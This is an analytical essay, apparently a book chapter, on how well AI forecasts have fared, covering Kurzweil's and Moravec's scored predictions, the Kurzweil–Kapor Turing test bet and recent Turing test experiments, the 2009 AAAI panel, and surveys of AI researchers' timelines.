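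Numerical predictions leave less room for interpretation, but the scorers still argued about them. Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 a supercomputer would do 20 million billion calculations a second, his estimate of the human brain's speed. When a critic called this "laughably wrong", he replied that IBM would have such a machine running in 2012, and it did. In 2010 the fastest computer had about an eighth of the predicted speed. If speed doubles every year, an eightfold shortfall is a three-year delay, so the critic and Kurzweil were describing the same error, measured in speed or in years.

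The general predictions about society were easier to mark wrong. The New Atlantis reported that Alex Knapp of *Forbes* had found most of the 2009 predictions to be false. It singled out the prediction that cheap computing would bring continued economic expansion. In 2009 the world economy was in its worst recession since the 1930s.

A high score would not prove foresight. Rennie examined Kurzweil's best-known success, his 1990 forecast that people would use networked computers for information and shopping. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on Minitel, a state telephone service, to look up numbers and buy tickets. Armstrong did not penalise trivial predictions, so a forecast like this gets full credit. That rule is sensible, because almost anything looks obvious afterwards, but it means that neither tally measures how hard the predictions were.

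### The scores for 2019

Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, made twenty years ahead. The 34 scorers made 3,078 judgements on 105 statements. According to Slashdot's summary, they judged 12 per cent of the predictions true, 12 per cent weakly true, 10 per cent undecidable, 15 per cent weakly false and 52 per cent false. The share judged at least weakly true was 24 per cent, down from 42 per cent in the earlier exercise.

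Some statements were hard to understand. One said that a growing part of most employment would be the worker's own learning, and that this somehow complicated another issue. A volunteer replying to Armstrong's call for scorers asked what Kurzweil was talking about. The scorers agreed unanimously on five statements, marking them all false. These were about virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and a convincing artificial sense of touch. The scorers rated the statement that a human underclass would still exist as the most accurate. The next most accurate said that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases still recorded almost everything they did, which was a much more impressive guess to make in 1999.

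Armstrong ran the study in the spring of 2020 but asked for judgements about 2019. The pandemic had just moved most teaching and many meetings online, as Kurzweil had predicted, but for a reason unrelated to his argument.

Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 a $4,000 machine would be as powerful as a human brain, which he put at about 20 quadrillion calculations a second. That year a $1,200 graphics card did about 13 trillion, so $4,000 bought about 45 trillion, or 1/450 of his figure. At the lower precision that neural networks can use, it bought about 1/50. Moravec's estimate for the brain was 200 times smaller than Kurzweil's, and by that standard the prediction came true roughly on time.

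### Moravec's timetable

Moravec's forecasts at Stanford were narrower, which makes them easier to check.

| Forecast in 2000 | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Factory vehicles that use three-dimensional maps and learn routes from ordinary workers | By 2005 | Seegrid, a company he co-founded in 2003, later sold them, but in far smaller numbers than he expected |
| A vacuum cleaner that maps the house, recharges and empties itself | Before 2010 | Separate machines did parts of this by 2010, and one did all of it in 2018 |
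| Larger household machines with arms | Around 2010 | In 2025 a company sold a vacuum cleaner with a small arm that could pick up socks |
| The first universal robot | Perhaps 2010 | Developers were still reporting success rates for simple tasks in tidy rooms in 2026 |

In the transcript at organism.earth, Moravec put the likely number of factory vehicles in the hundreds of thousands. Amazon alone had installed a million warehouse robots by July 2025. But most of them navigate by reading markers on the floor, which works because Amazon could build its warehouses around them. Moravec thought that machines much like these were holding the market back.

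The robot vacuum cleaner came earlier than Moravec had predicted and in a form he had not expected. iRobot began selling the Roomba in 2002 and had sold more than five million home robots by 2010. The first model had no map and no camera. It moved in spirals and straight lines, turned when it hit something, and relied on eventually crossing most of the floor. Moravec had said that a practical cleaner needed 1,000 MIPS of computing to build its maps, but the Roomba used a tiny fraction of that. Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, had argued for years that robots could do without detailed internal maps.

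How accurate this forecast was depends on who scores it, as with Kurzweil's prediction about jewellery. By 2010 customers could buy one robot cleaner that recharged itself, another that emptied its own dust and a third that mapped rooms with a laser, so Kurzweil would surely have marked the prediction correct. If one machine has to do everything Moravec described, he was about eight years too early, because iRobot's self-emptying, map-making model came out in 2018.

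He was less accurate about what would follow. He expected profits and public confidence from the vacuum cleaners to lead to larger robots and then to universal ones. The cleaners sold in the tens of millions but remained single-purpose machines, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. That October, the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 household humanoid, and said that its employees would remotely guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do on its own.

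Software also learned to converse and reason before any robot could reliably tidy a house, the reverse of Moravec's predicted order, in which abstract reasoning came last. In *Mind Children* (1988), he had already observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers do well on adult reasoning tests and very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old, which is now known as Moravec's paradox. He did not apply this to his timetable because he expected machines to follow the order in which animals had evolved.

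### The bet on the Turing test

Kurzweil's most important dated forecast is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In 2002 he bet on it with Mitchell Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002) sets the total stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil wins. Accounts of the bet often misstate who gets the money. In 2014, for example, the Daily Dot asked whether Kapor owed Kurzweil $20,000, though neither man can collect anything himself.

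The Daily Dot asked because a program called Eugene Goostman had just fooled 33 per cent of the judges in five-minute conversations at an event in Britain. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped to excuse its mistakes. The organisers took their pass mark of 30 per cent from Turing's prediction of what computers would achieve by 2000, which he had not meant as a pass mark. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the program lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims.

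His own rules are much stricter. Under the terms in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), a committee of three, with one member from each side, chooses three judges and three human "foils". Each judge interviews the computer and each foil by text message for two hours, 24 hours in all. The computer must persuade at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat those of at least two foils.

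The ranking is a hard test because even a perfect imitation would fail almost half the time. If the judges could see no difference and ranked the four candidates at random, the computer would pass the ranking in 9 trials out of 16, or 56 per cent. Each session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. In a three-trial session, a perfect imitation would have a 92 per cent chance of passing the ranking if one success were enough, and an 18 per cent chance if it needed all three. The committee would have to decide, and its decision could matter more than the quality of the machine.

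No experiment so far has come close to these conditions. The cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen ran the best-known one, released their first results in 2025, and described it in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 284 students and online workers. Each judge chatted with a person and a program side by side for up to five minutes, then decided which was human. Some programs were instructed to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Dolan (2026) gives the figures for a repeat with 15-minute conversations in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*.

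| Program | Judges who picked it as the human, 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, playing the character | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa 3.1, playing the character | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa 3.1, no character | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | not tested |

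A judge who guessed would pick the program half the time, so playing the character made the models at least as convincing as real people. Longer conversations may have helped the judges a little. LLaMa scored about the same at both lengths, but the longer test used only online workers, and with them it had scored 65 per cent in five minutes.

Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, removed the time limit and got the opposite result. The judge correctly identified the language model GPT-4-Turbo in 36 of 37 games. They argue that short limits explain the earlier successes. But GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, and Jones and Bergen point out that older models had failed this form of the test before. Since the two teams used different models and different time limits, their results can't show whether the model or the time limit made the difference.

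Kurzweil could not use either experiment to claim the money. The bet's two-hour interviews are eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longer test, and their judges were not specialists. In 61 per cent of games the judges made small talk, which language models are good at. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told the program to ignore its instructions, and a committee that included Kapor would presumably choose judges who knew such tricks. But models have improved a good deal since GPT-5, and users of the forecasting site Metaculus have given Kurzweil's side an 85 per cent chance.

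Whoever wins the bet, the result will matter less than both men expected in 2002. GPT-4o could write software and pass professional exams, yet without a character to play it did no better in a Turing test than ELIZA, which mostly turns the user's sentences into questions. The models that won did so by making mistakes and admitting ignorance. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" and not intelligence. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), an article from CHIA, an AI centre in Cambridge, says researchers had largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years before. Machines became useful for mathematics and programming without passing Kurzweil's test, so he could lose the bet and still have been roughly right about when machines would become intelligent.

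### What a record shows about later decades

Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment". The judgement about his self-assessment is better supported, because we can't tell whether someone is a good forecaster without knowing how others would have done, and nobody has scored a comparable list from 1999 by the same rules. Luu, in *Futurist predictions*, scored several futurists and gave the physicist Michio Kaku only 3 per cent, but used different standards from Armstrong's. Metatrends' *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, a 2026 newsletter by a business partner of Kurzweil's, still advertised him as 86 per cent accurate.

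The fall from 42 per cent to 24 suggests that his forecasts get worse with distance, though Armstrong allowed two years' grace for the 2009 predictions and apparently none for the 2019 ones. Groups of predictions also depend on the same technology. If virtual reality is late, a dozen statements about phone calls, medical examinations and sex are wrong together, so the 105 statements contain far fewer than 105 independent pieces of evidence. It would therefore be a mistake to extend the trend and give each prediction for 2029 a one-in-ten chance.

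The results for each group of predictions are more informative than the totals. One reader of Armstrong's results noticed that Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. Several of his software predictions for 2019, such as live captions, everyday machine translation and the wide use of neural networks, had come true only in the few years before. A new program can reach millions of people in weeks, but a new device has to be manufactured, sold and worked into people's habits, which also held back Moravec's robots.

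*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) studied Kurzweil's book alongside four other cases, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference. No forecaster can have a track record of predicting human-level AI, because it will arrive for the first time only once, so the best available evidence is how their related predictions turned out. For Kurzweil, this evidence favours his forecast of capable machines by about 2029, which depends mostly on software. It counts against his dates for uploading and for robots in the bloodstream, which depend on hardware and biology, the areas where he has most often expected progress too soon.

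## From chosen panels to surveys of researchers

Hofstadter in 2000 and the editors of *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 each chose whose opinions to present, so neither could show how common those opinions were among scientists. In 2008 the main professional society for AI researchers, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, set up a panel to consider the same forecasts. A few years later, researchers began sending questionnaires to hundreds, and then thousands, of their colleagues.

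### The association's panel

Eric Horvitz, the association's president and a Microsoft researcher, thought the profession would eventually have to respond to public talk of superintelligent machines. "Technologists are replacing religion," he said in The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009). He compared the appeal of their ideas to the Rapture's, as Zorpette had done a year earlier.

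Horvitz chaired the panel with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The association (AAAI) lists 25 panel members, including the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car had won a race across the Mojave desert in 2005. Nearly all of them worked on the technology in the forecasts, which was not true of the magazine's contributors.

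The members divided into three groups and argued by email and telephone for several months. In February 2009, 19 of them met for two days at Asilomar, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic experiments in 1975. The chairs chose the place partly for that association but thought the two situations were very different. The biologists had urgently needed to deal with experiments they could already do, while AI researchers openly called their field's progress somewhat disappointing. Six members presented the findings in an hour-long public session that July, according to IJCAI's *AAAI Study on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

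Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent machines. They suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. But the panel members agreed that more research on checking how complex systems might behave would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion", so that technical work could show how likely each version was.

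This is the closest thing to an official verdict from the profession, but little of it can be checked. AAAI had asked the panel to consider the "nature and timing" of successes in AI, and one of the three groups had that as its title. The chairs' account of that group's work covers privacy, cooperation between people and machines, and criminals who might use AI. It gives no dates or probabilities, and the chairs never explained the reasons for the scepticism. They called their report interim, and the version published in a book three years later was still the interim one.

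The panel's "overall" view was also not unanimous. David McAllester, who led the association's examination of the Singularity as chair of the group on pace and control, told the theorist Lance Fortnow that a singularity could come within a couple of decades and would definitely come eventually. According to Fortnow's blog post of 31 July 2009, McAllester expected computers first to learn to converse easily, which people would notice when automated help lines became helpful. Later, a computer would improve itself, and the improved version would do the same. Fortnow disagreed because he thought no machine could achieve human self-awareness. The chairs didn't record how many other panelists expected a singularity.

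Mitchell told The New York Times that he had gone into the meeting thinking Joy and Kurzweil were far off in their predictions. The meeting made him want to speak out, mainly about how much personal data companies and others were collecting.

The opinion article *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* criticizes the advice to reassure the public, listing it with Kurzweil's reassurances among several attempts to calm people's fears. Horvitz and Selman, however, thought Kurzweil's utopia was one of the things that frightened people.

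In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled a general feeling in 2009 that the subject needed careful study but no urgent action. Since then, he said, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear. Neural networks had made this possible once they had several orders of magnitude more computing power and data, which Selman counted as evidence for Moravec's view that hardware was what AI lacked. He added that researchers had not predicted the advance and that many had given up on neural networks. The panel had been comfortable partly because AI was progressing slowly, but progress sped up within a few years.

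In Microsoft's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz writes that a long-running project to assess AI's effects on society grew out of the panel.

### What people said on their own

Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist, posted a short note titled *What about the Singularity?* on his web page on 22 April 2006, three weeks before the first Singularity Summit. Kuipers (2006) wrote that on some days the technologies he worked with "scare the daylights out of me". He imagined his laboratory building a human-level AI at noon on a Friday and leaving to celebrate without switching it off. If it ran a million times as fast as a brain, the 72 hours until Monday noon would give it 72 million hours of thinking, or about 8,200 years.

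He did not worry much, because he expected the machine to go insane from boredom. A better reason not to fear that weekend is that a mind running a million times as fast as a brain needs a million times the computing power. By Moravec's estimate that is 10²⁰ instructions per second, and the fastest supercomputer of 2006 did less than 3 × 10¹⁴. A laboratory that had only just got one human-level mind running would probably be running it at about human speed.

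In 2009 Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis were starting Singularity University, a nine-week summer programme. Newsweek's *I, Robot* (Lyons, 2009) quoted a scientist who was going to teach there and who said Kurzweil was having "the single most public midlife crisis" of any man ever. The scientist asked for anonymity to avoid criticising a colleague in public. P. Z. Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota with no such tie to Kurzweil, criticised the Singularity under his own name, calling it a "New Age spiritualism".

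Kurzweil sent the magazine a long letter defending his predictions for 2009. He also said he had told Lyons only that he had a good chance of living forever, not that he was certain to. He didn't answer the anonymous teacher's remark, which would have been hard to answer because it was about his motives and contained no claim about computers or brains.

These cases show that the silence Hofstadter had complained about hid both skeptical and sympathetic opinions, so it did not prove that scientists held Kurzweil in contempt or had no answer to him. The teacher doubted Kurzweil but was too polite to say so, and McAllester's expectation of a singularity was lost in a summary of what 25 people thought. Scientists also get little credit for refuting a popular book, so many who had an opinion had no reason to publish it. A confidential questionnaire avoids most of these problems.

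### The fight over whether to discuss it at all

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who spent several years studying the dispute, complained in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that critics were attacking the legitimacy of the debate itself. An American think tank had called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking luddites for worrying about AI. Other critics refuted the plots of films such as *The Terminator*, although most writers on the Singularity had explicitly rejected the idea of a robot uprising.

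Eden also blamed the word "Singularity". He thought careful accounts of it shared three elements: superintelligence, accelerating change, and a break after which people can't foresee events. But the accounts differ on whether machines overtake people, which most of their writers fear, or people improve their own minds, which most of their writers welcome. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepted superintelligence and acceleration but saw no break, because he thought the next step would matter no more than earlier ones on a cosmic scale. Whether he believes in the Singularity therefore depends on the definition.

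Eden, Moor and two colleagues asked prominent experts for essays and known critics for a short rebuttal to each, so that the two sides would answer each other. They published the collection in 2012 as *Singularity Hypotheses* and reprinted the association's interim report in it under the heading "Skepticism". In his response to the report, the engineer Itamar Arel read its caution as frustration over a breakthrough that had not come, and warned that one might come fairly soon. He mentioned deep learning, then a small field, as a promising direction. That same year, a deep neural network won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

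Eden's method suited the question of whether the subject was legitimate, because people who print one another's objections have already agreed that it is worth arguing about. The method provides little evidence of how many scientists agreed with either side. Eden reported that nobody at his conference sessions in 2009 and 2010 had argued for ignoring the risks of AI, but people who held that view had little reason to attend. He also wrote that experts agreed much more about the timing of human-level AI than the public supposed, but the surveys contradict this.

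### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Polls of AI researchers go back to at least 1972, when the British researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists how long machines would take to reach adult human intelligence. About 17 per cent chose twenty years, 19 per cent fifty years, and 25 per cent more than fifty. At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, organisers asked when machines would simulate "every other aspect of human intelligence" besides learning. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 per cent said in more than fifty years and another 41 per cent said never. The wording probably raised the share who said never, because anyone who counted consciousness as an aspect of intelligence might well give that answer.

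*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports both polls and a larger one that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013. They avoided the words "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence" (AI with general abilities like a person's) because people associated those terms with particular camps. They invented the term "high-level machine intelligence" for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of such a machine existing, assuming no major disruption to science.

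| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 |
| Two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 |

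People who already believed in the goal were the keenest to reply. They gave 42 per cent of the answers, and many had just attended a conference that Müller and Bostrom hosted. Toby Walsh pointed out in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that only the 29 most cited authors were leading experts. But the median date those 29 gave was only ten years later, so the distortion was modest.

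The answers behind these averages also varied widely. The median year for an even chance was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because a few people gave dates centuries away. The averages leave out seven people who said there would never be an even chance.

Oren Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, suspected that Müller and Bostrom had made experts look too worried. In 2016 he polled the association's fellows, an honorary rank for distinguished members, and 80 of 193 replied. He asked when superintelligence would arrive, and 92.5 per cent said it was more than 25 years away or would never happen. His results are quite consistent with Müller and Bostrom's. The most cited authors in their survey gave an even chance of high-level machines by 2050, and an even chance of machines far better than any person within another thirty years. So they too expected superintelligence in 2080 or later.

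### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who had found the spreadsheet error in Armstrong and Sotala's work, led a series of larger surveys for the research group AI Impacts. Her team wrote to everyone who had recently published at major AI conferences, so the organisers no longer chose individuals to ask. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the 2016 survey, whose invitation didn't mention the subject so that people with strong views would be no more likely than others to accept. About 21 per cent replied. The team compared 406 respondents with 399 researchers who had ignored the invitation and found no large bias from the characteristics it could measure, but it couldn't compare their opinions.

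*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the next two surveys, which had 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The researchers paid people to take part and set a harder standard than Müller and Bostrom had, asking when unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to consider when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

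The 2022 and 2023 surveys also covered the intelligence explosion, in a more precise form than the 2009 panel had used. Respondents read an argument that if AI systems did nearly all research and development, their improvements would speed up further progress, and technological progress could become more than ten times faster in less than five years. The median respondent gave an even chance (41 to 60 per cent) that the argument was broadly correct, the same as in 2016.

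This result can't be compared directly with the 2009 panel's "overall skepticism", because the two questions were different. The survey asked respondents to suppose that machines already did the research. Someone could think such machines would lead to an explosion and also think they were a century away, and the 2009 panel may have been considering both the machines' arrival and what would follow. An even chance was also the middle of the five possible answers, which undecided people tend to choose. Fewer than 8 per cent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

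Their other answers suggest that they expected slower change than an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 20 per cent chance that progress would speed up dramatically within two years of high-level machines, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty. For machines vastly better than people at every profession, the chances were 10 per cent and 60 per cent.

The 2009 panel had wanted to tell the public that radical outcomes were unlikely. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run effect of high-level machines would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. This is far below the 30 to 50 per cent that a listener remembered from Joy's talk at Stanford, but it is still too high to be reassuring.

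### Two questions, 69 years apart

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents, chosen at random, when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that machines could do it better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the year by which respondents as a group thought each milestone had a 50 per cent chance of being reached.

| Survey | Response rate | Machines can do every task | Machines can do every occupation |
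|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

Occupations consist of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The date in the last column should therefore never be later than the one before it, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. Psychologists call this a framing effect, in which the wording of much the same question changes the answer. Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but the two sets of questions did differ. Before answering about all occupations, people had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about jobs like surgery may have made them reluctant to say that machines will do everything by 2047.

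Answers also depended on whether people were given a probability and asked for a year, or given a year and asked for a probability. The first group put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. The 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023 is therefore better evidence than either date, because the wording stayed the same.

### Two recent polls

In March 2025 the association published another study of AI's future, this time with a survey. Of the 475 people who replied, mostly academics, 76 per cent thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The result does not show when respondents expected it to arrive, since someone could reject scaling and still expect a new idea to succeed within ten years. The forecast is also hard to score, because the strongest models of 2026 combine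 greater scale with newer ways of training models to reason, and people could disagree about whether that counts as a current approach.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, polled AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when they expected AI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

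### How the forecasts have done

It is too early to score a forecast of an even chance by 2040, but Michie's 1972 poll is old enough for a partial check. The respondents who chose twenty years were wrong, though there were fewer of them than their field's reputation for wild promises would suggest. Those who chose fifty years came much closer, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, although it did not match adult human intelligence.

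Researchers have done worse at predicting the route. Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to high-level machine intelligence, and respondents could choose several. Cognitive science came first with 48 per cent, followed by neural networks with 40 per cent, faster hardware with 37 and large data sets with 36. Engineers combined the last three to build language models. Copying the whole brain, part of Kurzweil's plan, was chosen by 46 per cent of the people from the general intelligence conferences and by none of the most cited authors, who have been right about this so far.

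In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about 39 narrower tasks. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems or solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as the company announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

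Researchers have not always underestimated the pace of progress, however. The 2023 respondents gave later dates than the 2016 group for 15 of the 18 tasks that both had dated. Either the 2016 group had been too optimistic about these, or people tend to answer "about ten years" regardless of when they are asked. The researchers' date for machines that could do every task moved one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 appeared in that period. It then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's release. The researchers seem to have been reacting to events that the public also noticed, rather than drawing on inside knowledge.

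The best recent check on these forecasts is Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review, which covers 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had already reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. By September the best models had reached 94 per cent.

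Eighteen months is a short time, and benchmarks and revenue are easier to forecast than the year in which machines can do every job. But the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's poll were the kinds of people who had just underestimated progress, which is a reason to suspect that 2047 and 2050 are too late. Those dates could also be too early, because machines would have to do even the job that is hardest to automate, and progress in mathematics doesn't show how long that will take.
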